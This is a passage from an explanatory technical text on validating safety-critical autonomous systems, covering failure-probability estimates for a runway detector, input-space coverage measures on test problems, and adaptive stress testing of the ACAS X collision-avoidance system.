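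The estimate of 0.0058 is 58 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the estimate is per picture and the limit is per approach. Suppose the camera takes 100 pictures during an approach and the detector misses the runway in each with a probability of 0.58%, independently of the others. It would then miss at least one picture in 44% of approaches and would practically never miss all 100. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because an approach that is too steep in one picture is usually still too steep in the next. To compare the detector with the limit, engineers have to decide how many misses in a row make an approach a failure, and then test whole approaches.

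The estimate also applies to simulated pictures. Moss and colleagues suggest repeating some of the tested inputs, chosen because they are safe to fly, in a real aircraft and comparing the detector's outputs. Test flights alone could hardly establish such a low failure probability. Xwing's system had made more than 500 automatic landings by the time the electric air taxi developer Joby Aviation bought Xwing's autonomy division in 2024, according to FlightGlobal. Even if 500 landings had all been flawless, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 0.6% per landing. It would take about 30,000 flawless landings to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000.

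In 2023, Moss and colleagues wrote that their method was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Xwing had submitted its certification plan that April, aiming to fly commercial cargo without a pilot on board. In September 2026, a Cessna Caravan with the successor system flew 3,199 miles across the United States without its safety pilot touching the controls, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). The aircraft flew under an experimental certificate for research and development, and the FAA required the safety pilot, as Clubic's *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote* reports. Two months later, Joby's chief executive still described sustained uncrewed operations as a goal, according to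 Ellison's *Air Force Expands Joby Autonomy Funding to Nearly $37 Million*.

The software has also changed since 2023. Joby announced the first flight of a new version in May 2026 (Urban Air Mobility News, *Joby reports first flight of the latest version of its Superpilot™ autonomy*). Retraining a neural network can change which inputs it fails on, so the estimate of 0.0058 applies only to the 2023 prototype. Engineers would have to run new tests and fit a new surrogate to estimate a later detector's failure probability.

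## Three test problems with known failures: what input-space coverage shows and misses

The runway detector's true failure regions are unknown, so nobody can check whether a coverage of 0.681 was high enough to find them all. Moss and colleagues also ran their method on three artificial problems with known failure regions. These problems show how coverage and failure rate relate to the error in the estimated failure probability.

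### Measuring the gaps between tests

The dispersion of a set of tests is the distance from the worst-covered input to its nearest test:

dispersion = max over all inputs x of (distance from x to the nearest test)

Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 1, and a tester has run it at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.55. The input furthest from any test is 1, and its distance to the nearest test, 0.45, is the dispersion. If the tester adds a test at 0.9, the furthest input is midway between 0.05 and 0.5, and the dispersion falls to 0.225.

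Dispersion bounds the length of any failure interval that the tests can miss. Every interval longer than 0.45 contains at least one of the four tests, so if all four pass, no interval longer than 0.45 consists entirely of failures.

However, dispersion depends on a single gap, so a tester could halve every other gap without changing it. Corso and colleagues call dispersion overly conservative and hard to compute for many inputs. They describe an alternative based on the average gap, which they credit to a 2004 paper by Esposito and others. It was first used in test generation for control systems, to judge how thoroughly a search had explored a system's possible states.

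The average version lays a grid of reference points over the input space:

C = 1 − (1/δ) Σ min(d_j, δ) / n

Here n is the number of grid points, δ is the spacing between them, and d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. Because each distance is capped at δ, a grid point far from any test lowers C no more than one at distance δ. C is 1 if every grid point has a test on it and 0 if no test is closer than δ to any grid point.

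For the first three tests and a grid of five points, δ is 0.25:

| Grid point | Nearest test | Distance | Distance after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 0.70, so C = 1 − 0.70/(5 × 0.25) = 0.44. Adding a test at 0.9 reduces the last two distances to 0.15 and 0.10 and raises C to 0.60.

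### A coverage score depends on its grid

On a grid of nine points, the same three tests score 0.27 instead of 0.44, and on a grid of 101 points, 0.03. The score falls because a finer grid requires a test closer to each reference point.

Even a perfect score depends on the grid. Tests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 get a coverage score of 1 on the five-point grid, because each grid point has a test on it, but the same tests get 0.56 on the nine-point grid. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same grid, bounds and distance measure. For the runway detector, the distance between two inputs combines degrees of glide slope with nautical miles, so the score also depends on how the tester scales the two.

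Moss and colleagues don't state their grid spacing, but in their comparison, 999 uniformly random tests scored 0.673, which fits a grid of roughly 20 points per side, or 400 in total. On such a grid, 90 tests can't score much above 0.25, because each test can add little more than one grid point's worth of coverage. A low score may therefore mean only that the run was short.

Grids also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Moss and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as roll angle, time of day and weather to the runway tests. With 20 points per input, these three would increase the grid from 400 points to 3.2 million. The flight plans in the trajectory predictor study have 48 inputs, so a grid with 20 points per input would need about 3 × 10^62 points.

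Even with only two points per input, the grid for a flight plan has about 280 trillion points. If a tester placed 5,000 tests exactly on grid points, coverage would be about 0.00000000002. Estimating the average from a random sample of grid points would make the calculation feasible, but the score would still be practically zero and would hardly distinguish a good set of tests from a bad one.

### Star discrepancy

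Another coverage measure asks whether each part of the input space contains its fair share of the tests. Nahhal and Dang (2007), in *Test Coverage for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, developed it for systems that combine continuous quantities with separate modes, such as a heating system with a temperature and an on/off switch. Dang and Nahhal (2009), in *Coverage-guided test generation for continuous and hybrid systems*, give the full definition. Take every box that starts at the lowest corner of the space, and compare the share of tests inside it with its share of the volume. The star discrepancy is the largest difference:

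D* = max over boxes J of | (tests in J)/k − vol(J)/vol(B) |

Here k is the number of tests and B is the whole space. Coverage is 1 − D*, averaged over the modes if the system has several.

In the example with tests at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.55, the box from 0 to 0.55 contains all the tests but only 55% of the range, so D* is 0.45 and coverage is 0.55. Adding a test at 0.9 raises coverage to 0.75. Dang and Nahhal illustrate the measure with sets of 100 points in a square. Two sequences designed to spread points evenly have discrepancies of 0.048 and 0.050, compared with 0.1 for points from an ordinary random number generator.

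The restriction to boxes from one corner is necessary. Corso and colleagues describe the maximum as running over all possible subregions, which, taken literally, would include a region made of tiny patches around the tests. That region holds every test but has almost no volume, so any finite set of tests would have a discrepancy close to 1, however well the tester spread them.

Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread, so an extra test can lower the coverage based on it. If the tester adds a fifth test at 0.95, this coverage falls from 0.75 to 0.70, because two of the five tests now lie in the top tenth of the range. The grid-based score rises from 0.60 to 0.64. It cannot fall, because an extra test never increases the distance from a grid point to its nearest test. A search that concentrates tests around failures can therefore lower star-discrepancy coverage without creating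 any new gap.

Computing D* exactly for k tests with d inputs takes roughly k^(1 + d/2) steps. For 1,000 tests, that means about a million steps with two inputs and 10^18 with ten. Dang and Nahhal instead divide the space into a limited number of boxes and calculate lower and upper bounds on D*. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into quarters, for example, shows that D* for the first three tests is between 0.25 and 0.5.

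Dang and Nahhal also use these bounds to choose new tests. Their algorithm grows a tree of states that the system has reached. In each round, it picks a mode, favouring those with the most uneven coverage. It then picks a box, favouring those where a new state would improve coverage. It draws a random target in that box, finds the nearest state in the tree and looks for a control input that moves the system from there towards the target. It then adds the resulting state to the tree. They report that their prototype can handle systems with up to 100 dimensions.

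### When new tests add little coverage

For long sequences of inputs, testers may prefer to measure how much of the system's state space the tests have reached, because it can be much smaller than the space of input sequences. However, Kim, Esposito and Kumar explain in *An RRT-Based Algorithm for Testing and Validating Multi-Robot Controllers* that a tester's disturbances usually can't steer a system wherever the tester wants, so only a small part of the state space is reachable.

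This causes problems for a rule that stops testing at a fixed coverage. If the system can reach only 30% of the states, coverage may level off near 0.3, and a tester waiting for 0.9 would never stop. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy from the 2004 paper by Esposito and others, which is to measure the growth in coverage:

growth = (increase in coverage) / (number of tests added)

In the worked example, the test at 0.9 produced a growth of 0.16 on the five-point grid. Testing can stop when growth falls below a chosen threshold.

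Low growth can also mean that the search has stopped testing the gaps. If the fourth test had been at 0.525, coverage would have stayed at 0.44 and growth would have been zero, even though the range from 0.55 to 1 was untested. A search that keeps returning to a known failure region would produce the same pattern.

Coverage growth also has to slow eventually, because coverage can't exceed 1. With the grid-based measure, at most 1,000 tests in any run can each add 0.001 or more, so any search that runs long enough will meet a stopping threshold of that size. Before stopping, a tester could aim a few tests at the largest remaining gaps. If coverage measures states and these tests fail to reach the gaps, the system may be unable to enter them. If it measures inputs that the tester can set freely, the tests will fill the gaps, and the earlier low growth was due to how the search chose tests.

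### Three problems with known answers

Each of the three artificial problems has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first, called Representative, is the one with a failure region shaped like the runway detector's. Both inputs range from −10 to 5, and the system fails when

(x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)² ≤ 200

In the operational model, the most typical input is x₁ = −10 and x₂ = −2.5, which is far outside the failure region. Integrating the model over that region gives a failure probability of about 4 in 100 million.

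The Squares problem has two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Both inputs range from 0 to 10 and follow bell curves with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. In the Mixture problem, they range from −6 to 6, and the system fails when

(x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)² ≤ 15

This inequality produces three separate failure regions with smooth edges. The operational model has peaks at −2 and 2 for each input. One region lies right beside a peak, and the failure probability is around 9%.

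Moss and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 999 tests. Four ignore the test results: uniform random draws, an evenly spaced grid, Latin hypercube sampling and a Sobol sequence. Latin hypercube sampling cuts the range of each input into equal slices and uses each slice once. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points that spreads evenly as it gets longer. The fifth uses the three selection rules from the runway study. For each method, they fitted the same kind of surrogate and calculated the failure probability from it in the same way.

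| How the tests were chosen | Coverage | Error on Representative | Error on Squares | Error on Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draws | 0.673 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 0.682 | 44.8% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| Sobol sequence | 0.719 | 51.2% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Evenly spaced grid | 0.774 | 58.2% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| Three selection rules | 0.638, 0.643 and 0.663 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

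Each of the first four methods has the same coverage on all three problems, because coverage depends only on where the tests are. The selection rules' scores differ between problems because the rules choose each new test using earlier verdicts and the operational model. The table gives these scores in the order of the columns.

The evenly spaced grid has the highest coverage, 0.774, but its error ranges from 0.3% to 58.2%. A tester who knew only the coverage could not tell which error to expect. On Squares, the grid's error is about 36 times as large as that of the selection rules, despite its higher coverage.

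Among the four methods that ignore the results, more coverage didn't reliably help either. On Representative, error rises with coverage across all four. The two methods with the smallest errors have the lowest coverage on Squares but the highest on Mixture. Moss and colleagues averaged over only three runs, so chance may explain some of the differences between the random methods.

### Why equal coverage can give unequal errors

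The error depends mostly on how far the failures are from typical inputs. On Mixture, the density at the most likely failure found is 96% of the operational model's peak. On Squares, it is about a sixtieth of the peak, and on Representative, less than a three-millionth. All four methods that ignore the results have their largest errors on Representative and their smallest on Mixture.

When failures lie far out in the tail of the operational model, nearly all the failure probability comes from a short stretch of the failure boundary. On Representative, this stretch is near x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 0.5. Moving the boundary there by 0.1 changes the failure probability by a factor of about 1.5. The evenly spaced tests are almost 0.5 apart, so the surrogate can easily misplace the boundary by 0.1. Extra tests elsewhere raise coverage without reducing this error.

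A surrogate can map the failure region accurately and still give a poor estimate of the failure probability. With the evenly spaced tests, the surrogate agreed with the true system on 99.3% of the input space in the Representative problem, yet its estimated failure probability was wrong by 58%. The remaining 0.7% included inputs that accounted for much of the failure probability. The selection rules place many of their tests along the part of the failure boundary where inputs are likely, which explains their small error despite lower coverage.

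The known formula also shows how close each method came to the most likely failure. On Representative, the highest density at any failing input is about 6.9 × 10^−8. The selection rules found a failure with a density of 5.8 × 10^−8, and Latin hypercube sampling found one with a density of 2.5 × 10^−8. The reported values fall short of the true maximum by between about a sixth and almost two thirds. Coverage doesn't reveal this difference, since Latin hypercube sampling had the higher coverage score.

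### Which measure tracked accuracy in short runs

Moss and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They tried every combination of the three selection rules on Squares, with 90 tests per combination, repeated five times.

| Rules used | Failure rate | Coverage | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.044 | 0.233 | 4.4% |
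| Boundary refinement | 0.411 | 0.056 | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling | 0.707 | 0.066 | 21.7% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 0.189 | 0.159 | 18.5% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 0.436 | 0.087 | 24.8% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 0.318 | 0.163 | 10.1% |
| All three | 0.298 | 0.138 | 3.6% |

Failure sampling alone has the highest failure rate, but its error is about six times the error from using all three rules together. The tests it runs in a known region would be more useful elsewhere for estimating the failure probability.

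Across the seven rows, runs with more coverage tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.75), and runs with higher failure rates tended to be less accurate (about −0.68). A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. If coverage and accuracy were unrelated, seven rows would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time. All seven rows come from one problem. Exploration and boundary refinement always take the highest-scoring input and involve no random choice, so the five repeats of each row without failure sampling should be identical, which makes them in effect a single run.

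Coverage also doesn't identify the best row. All three rules together have the smallest error but only the fourth-highest coverage. Exploration alone has the highest coverage, but only about 4 of its 90 tests failed. Its error is small, but the most likely failure it found has about an eighth the density of the most likely one that the three rules found together. A developer would therefore have learned less from this run about which failure to fix first.

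The ablation and the longer comparison seem to disagree about coverage, but the number of tests may explain this. With 90 tests, a search that explores little can miss one of the two squares, as boundary refinement alone probably did. With 999 evenly spaced tests, the gaps are too small for either square to fit between tests. The remaining error then comes from estimating exactly where the boundaries lie, and more even coverage does little to reduce it.

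On Squares, 999 evenly spaced tests are about 0.32 apart, so their dispersion, the largest distance from any input to its nearest test, is about 0.22. Any circular failure region with a larger radius must contain a test, so a run without failures would rule out any circular failure region that fills more than about 0.16% of the input space. It wouldn't rule out a narrow strip of failures between two rows of tests, even if the strip had a larger area.

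The two experiments also show why a growth threshold is a poor guide to accuracy. With all three rules, coverage was 0.138 after 90 tests and 0.643 after 999. If both scores come from the same grid, the average increase per test fell from about 0.0015 in the first 90 tests to 0.0006 in the rest. Over the same period, the error fell from 3.6% to 0.7%. A tester who stopped because growth had dropped by more than half could have missed much of that improvement.

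### Coverage for systems with many inputs

For systems with dozens of inputs, testers can count combinations of values instead of measuring distances. They divide each input into a few categories and check how many of the possible pairs appear in at least one test. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a version called k-projection coverage, where k is the number of inputs in each combination.

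If each of the 48 numbers in a flight plan has three categories, there are about 8 × 10^22 complete combinations but only 10,152 pairs of values. Each test covers 1,128 of these pairs, so a moderate number of tests could cover them all.

However, full coverage of pairs can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose a tester varies weather (sun or rain), light (day or night) and airport (A or B). Four tests cover every pair: sun by day at A, sun by night at B, rain by day at B, and rain by night at A. The coverage is 1, but nobody has tested a rainy night at B. Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the categories, because a single "rain" category would treat drizzle and a cloudburst as the same condition.

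Combination counts are especially useful for photographs and other data without a natural distance between inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2021) describes measures of how combinatorial coverage differs between data sets, which a tester can use to look for combinations that occur in one set but not in another. The measures are for black-box systems, including those based on neural networks. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* recommends combinatorial coverage for finding where even a large training set is inadequate.

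Some missing combinations may not be worth testing. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, which the measure might flag because it is absent from the data. They recommend filtering flagged combinations by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain. Likelihood then affects which tests are chosen, but not the coverage score.

Another option is to measure coverage inside a neural network. Sahu and Carlan record which neurons respond to each input and use these activation patterns to find combinations of learned features that the test data lacks. Two photographs may differ in thousands of pixels but activate the same neurons, so this measure would count them as similar. But the score depends on the network, and retraining can change it even if the test set stays the same. The tester also needs access to the network's internal values, so the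 test is no longer purely black-box.

### Whether more coverage finds more faults

Evenly spread tests have a clear advantage over random ones when the failures form a compact region of moderate size. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the system fails on a single interval of length 0.1. Ten tests spaced 0.1 apart, from 0.05 to 0.95, always hit that interval, while ten independent random tests miss it 35% of the time. If the failing inputs were instead scattered across the range in thousands of tiny pieces, even spacing would have little or no advantage.

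Chen, Kuo and Liu used discrepancy and dispersion to select the next test in adaptive random testing, a method that chooses random tests but keeps them well apart. In their simulations and experiments, this spread the tests more evenly and improved the method's ability to detect failures. The work dates back to a 2007 conference paper and concerns conventional software, so it offers only indirect support for coverage measures based on neurons or combinations of categories.

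The link between coverage and defect detection is weaker for machine learning. In 2024, Sahu and Carlan wrote that there was still no indication of how data quality metrics, including scenario coverage, help to detect or reduce defects. They then tried a process combining several of these metrics on two systems, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks in images. Both systems performed worse on the enlarged test sets than on the original ones, which they take as a sign that the new data exposes more weaknesses.

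This result is hard to interpret. After adding data to raise coverage, testers measure performance on the new data and can then keep the examples on which the system does badly. If they do, their selection partly causes the drop in performance. The process also adds noise and creates difficult examples in other ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A fairer test would compare two sets of the same size, one chosen for coverage and one at random, and count the distinct faults each reveals.

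How much even coverage helps also depends on the purpose of the tests. Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2021), in *Space Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation Validation*, consider evenly spread tests often the most effective and efficient way to collect data for evaluating a simulation's overall behaviour. For finding rare failures, a search that learns from earlier results can do better. *基于贝叶斯优化的机载智能避让系统安全性评估*, a Chinese study of an airborne avoidance system, reports that Bayesian optimisation, with few tests, located failure boundaries in more detail and estimated the failure probability more precisely than uniform or plain random sampling.

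A tester who can run only a limited number of tests could therefore spread them evenly until the gaps are smaller than the smallest failure region worth finding, then run the rest near any failures found. With two inputs, the even spread may take only a few hundred tests. With 48, it is impossible to make the gaps small enough for failure regions of any realistic size, so the tester has to decide in advance which inputs or combinations matter. To cover what the tests leave out, Sahu and Carlan add a monitor that checks inputs during operation and restricts the system's output when an input is unlike the known data.

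## An aircraft collision-avoidance system: ranking failures by likelihood to decide what to fix

Developers who find many failures can rank them by how likely they are in operation to decide which to fix first. Researchers did this with prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions.

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows rules that experts wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up a score for each possible advisory in a table that its developers computed in advance (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

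In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. A test fails if it ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which means two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment.

### How the search scores an encounter

Each test simulates an encounter second by second, for up to 50 seconds. Every second, the simulator draws each pilot's commands for acceleration, vertical speed and turning from an operational model based on a large amount of US radar data. The simulated pilot follows each advisory exactly after a delay of five seconds, or three if the advisory changes an earlier one. The simulated sensors have no noise, so whether an encounter ends in an NMAC depends on the starting positions, how the pilots fly and the advisories ACAS X issues.

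Adaptive stress testing rewards the search after every second and again at the end:

reward for each second = log p(x_t | s_t)

final reward = R_E if the encounter ends in an NMAC, and −d otherwise

Here x_t is the set of commands drawn at second t, s_t is the situation at that moment, and p is the model's probability density for those commands in that situation. R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.

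The rewards are logarithms because the likelihood of a whole encounter is the product of the densities at each step, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, densities of 0.1 and 0.01 multiply to 0.001, and their natural logarithms, −2.3 and −4.6, add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. A search that maximises the sum of the rewards therefore maximises the likelihood of the encounter.

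The bonus for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), R_E, has to be large enough for any NMAC to score higher than any miss. If R_E is zero, an NMAC with a log-likelihood of −40 scores −40, and a more likely encounter, with a log-likelihood of −20 and a miss distance d of 1,000 ft, scores −1,020. If the tester measured d in nautical miles, the penalty for the miss would be only 0.16, and that encounter would score −20.16, higher than the NMAC. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a version for ACAS X with an infinite penalty for every encounter without an NMAC. This removes the problem, but the search no longer gets any information about which misses were close.

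The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled code, with no access to its internal state, so the search could not save an encounter halfway and return to it. Instead, the search chose a seed for the random number generator at each second. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there. Engineers could replay any failure in the same way.

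### NMACs between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions from the encounter model and gave the search 2,000 simulated runs from each. The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of them. For the other 82, they could not tell whether an NMAC was impossible or the search had missed one.

This 18% is a poor measure of the risk in flight. In random tests of a later prototype, about 0.017% of nearly 6 million encounters from the same model ended in an NMAC. Lee and colleagues also compared the search with random sampling from 100 starting positions, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The search found more NMACs the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

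They then grouped the NMACs by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot started to climb when already below the other aircraft. Other NMACs involved fast turns, pilots who at first manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Most had more than one of these causes, so the groups overlap.

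In one altitude crossing, the NMAC came after 36 seconds, and the path has a density of 5.3 × 10^−18 under the encounter model. Lee and colleagues call this an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so it can be used to compare encounters but is not the probability that this one happens. In another encounter, one aircraft turned fast while the other descended fast, and the NMAC came after 48 seconds. This path has a density of 6.5 × 10^−17, about 12 times as high, yet it is the one that Lee and colleagues call operationally very unlikely.

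The encounter model can also be wrong about how pilots behave. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less common. The simulator left out the effect of these warnings, so Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than the model predicts.

### Conflicting instructions among three aircraft

With three aircraft, the search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting positions. The aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and all flew towards its centre.

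Some of these NMACs came from the way aircraft coordinate. Under ACAS X, each pair of aircraft exchanges messages so that one climbs and the other descends. In a group of three, an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally this happens to only one aircraft, which stays level while the others fly above or below it. In these NMACs, all three received conflicting messages, so they were given the same instruction and approached one another without gaining vertical separation.

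One such path has a density of 5.8 × 10^−7. The path to another NMAC, in which an aircraft was caught between one below it and one descending from above, has a density of only 1.0 × 10^−16. These densities match the experts' priorities. Lee and colleagues call the conflicting messages an important case but doubt that the trapped aircraft had any satisfactory way out.

The product that the search maximises covers only what happens after the start, not how rarely three aircraft converge on one point. A developer would need separate data on that before comparing these NMACs with those between two aircraft.

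### Failures in one system but not the other

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To find these situations, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in two simulators with the same seeds, a method they call differential stress testing. The search rewards paths where the system under test has an NMAC and the baseline system keeps the aircraft far apart. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both simulated encounters, which can differ once the two systems give different advice. The path with the highest reward is therefore not always the most likely failure of the system under test.

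They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System that fails | System that avoids the NMAC | Paths with an NMAC | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

As with the flight plans, many of these paths may be near-copies, so it is better to compare the number of starting positions. If the search were equally likely to succeed in both directions, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. Random tests provide much stronger evidence. On three sets of encounters, the largest with 75 million, ACAS X reduced the probability of an NMAC by 17% to 54%.

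Among the published examples, the densest path on which only ACAS X fails has a density of 2.7 × 10^−4, and the densest on which only TCAS fails has a density of 8.4 × 10^−9. A developer who compared the two systems by these densities would wrongly prefer TCAS.

The individual paths are more useful for understanding how the systems differ. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because TCAS reversed its advice and the pilots' delayed responses kept bringing them back together. In the same situation, ACAS X issued its advice slightly earlier and did not change it.

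### What reached the developers

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X development team, which used them to assess risk and guide its work. The team already knew about the conflicting messages among three aircraft, but the search gave it a concrete example. The developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on the problem.

In September 2018, the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that by 2025, the version that replaces TCAS on airliners had a published standard and an FAA order on how manufacturers should build it. TCAS was still the mandated system, and they expect it to remain in service long after ACAS X is introduced.

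Katz and colleagues consider flight tests essential alongside simulation. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later operated the system across the United States for nine months, which revealed that they needed to adjust its traffic warnings and its tracking of other aircraft.

### The case for ranking by likelihood

In an uncertain environment, almost any system can be made to fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a self-driving car's lane too late to be avoided. A search that accepts any failure can keep producing variations of this crash, and the self-driving car's developers would learn little from them.

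Trying to prevent every such failure can also make a system worse. ACAS X could alert pilots earlier in case another aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, but it would then also alert them in more encounters that would have ended safely. Frequent unnecessary alerts tire pilots and reduce their trust in the system. Developers therefore need to know how often each kind of failure would happen, and a failure's likelihood is relevant to that. The histogram of log-likelihoods for the runway detector had the same purpose.

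Koren and colleagues add that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. They acknowledge, though, that a search can return a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall. Even if the search finds the most likely path, the bound applies to each path separately, not to their combined probability. A million failures that each have half the maximum density can together be far more probable than the small region around the most likely one.

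### Densities change with the units

Suppose a system fails at speeds of 10 and 40 metres per second, and the operational model gives these speeds densities of 0.01 and 0.02. The failure at 40 appears to be twice as likely. Now suppose the tester describes the same motion by its kinetic energy per kilogram, which is v²/2 for a speed v. Near speed v, a change of one unit in speed changes this energy by about v units. The same probability is therefore spread over v times as many units:

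density in energy = density in speed / v

The densities become 0.01/10 = 0.001 and 0.02/40 = 0.0005. The failure at 10 metres per second now appears twice as likely as the other, although the system and its environment have not changed.

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this objection to methods that detect unusual data by its low density. It applies even if the density model is perfect, so collecting more data doesn't help. Converting an input to another scale can change the ranking of failures if the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others, as converting speed to energy does. Converting feet to metres doesn't change the ranking when all failures have the same number of inputs, because it multiplies every density by the same factor.

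A partial fix is to convert each input to a standard normal scale, on which its values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A speed that only 2% of flights exceed becomes 2.05 on this scale, and so does the corresponding energy. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) uses this scale because distances on it have the same meaning whatever the original distributions were.

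However, the converted value measures how extreme an input is, which can differ from how rare it is. If half of all aircraft climb and half descend, level flight is in the middle and converts to 0. The new scale then treats level flight as the most typical case, even though hardly any aircraft fly level.

### A dense point can have little probability around it

As with the runway detector, the density at a single failing input doesn't account for the size of the failure region around it. Suppose one region has a density of 10 and an area of 0.001, and another has a density of 1 and an area of 0.05. Multiplying density by area gives probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05. The second region causes five times as many failures, but a ranking by density would put it below the first.

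A search for the most likely failure may also never reach the larger region, because it can converge on a single path, like the search that kept finding much the same bad moon landing. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticises this weakness.

### A typical input can look very unlikely

The density of an input with many numbers can be tiny even if nothing about it is unusual. Take 48 independent numbers, as many as in the flight plans for the trajectory predictor, and suppose each follows a standard normal distribution. The log-density is

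log p(x) = constant − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₄₈²)/2

The probability density is highest when all 48 numbers are zero. The square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to 48 on average. A typical input therefore lies about 24 log units (half that sum) below the peak, where the density is about 26 billion times lower. About 95% of inputs lie between 15 and 35 log units below the peak, and inputs close to the peak almost never occur. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* (Alibrandi, Alani and Koh, 2015) describes the same effect geometrically: in many dimensions, random points lie in a very thin shell far from the centre.

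This can put failure modes in the wrong order. Suppose the system fails if the first number exceeds 3, and also if the sum of all 48 squares exceeds 69:

| Cause of failure | Most likely failure, in log units below the peak | Probability of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| One large deviation | 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Many moderate deviations | 34.5 | 2.5% |

The most likely failure caused by one large deviation has about 10^13 times the probability density of the most likely failure caused by many moderate deviations. But the moderate deviations cause about 18 times as many failures, because they can add up to a failure in so many ways.

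Structural engineers have long used the most likely failure to estimate failure probability. In the first-order reliability method, they measure that failure's distance from the peak on the standard normal scale, then look up the probability that a single normal variable exceeds that distance. For the large deviation, the distance is 3 and the estimate of 0.13% is exact. For the moderate deviations, the distance is 8.3 and the estimate is about 5 × 10^−17, but the true probability is 2.5%.

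Alibrandi and colleagues say the method may work well for many engineering problems with many inputs. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) cites Katafygiotis and Zuev on strongly nonlinear problems, and warns that failures close to the most likely one may not account for most of the failure probability.

The ACAS X encounters have even more inputs, with up to six pilot commands every second, so the density of 5.3 × 10^−18 doesn't by itself show that the failing encounter was unusual. Engineers could simulate ordinary encounters from the same starting position for 36 seconds and compare their densities with that of the failure. If most also had densities near 10^−18, the failing encounter would be as typical as the rest.

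### Paths of different lengths

Densities of paths with different numbers of steps have different units, so the ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a disturbance has a density of 2 per metre at every step. A one-step path then has a density of 2 and a three-step path has a density of 8, so the longer path ranks first. In centimetres, the density at each step is 0.02. The one-step path has a density of 0.02 and the three-step path 0.000008, so the shorter path ranks first.

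The published densities of the two ACAS X paths can't establish which encounter is more likely, because the paths differ in duration. The 36-second path has a density of 5.3 × 10^−18, and the 48-second path has a density of 6.5 × 10^−17, about 12 times higher. Suppose the model assigns a density to one aircraft's vertical speed every second. Measuring that speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second would divide the path's density by 60 for each second it lasts. The longer path's density would fall by an additional factor of 60^12, or about 2 × 10^21, leaving it far below the shorter path's.

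Averaging over the steps removes the effect of length but also discards the probability of the whole path. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 for a path of any length, but the probability of the whole path is 35% for 10 steps and 0.5% for 50.

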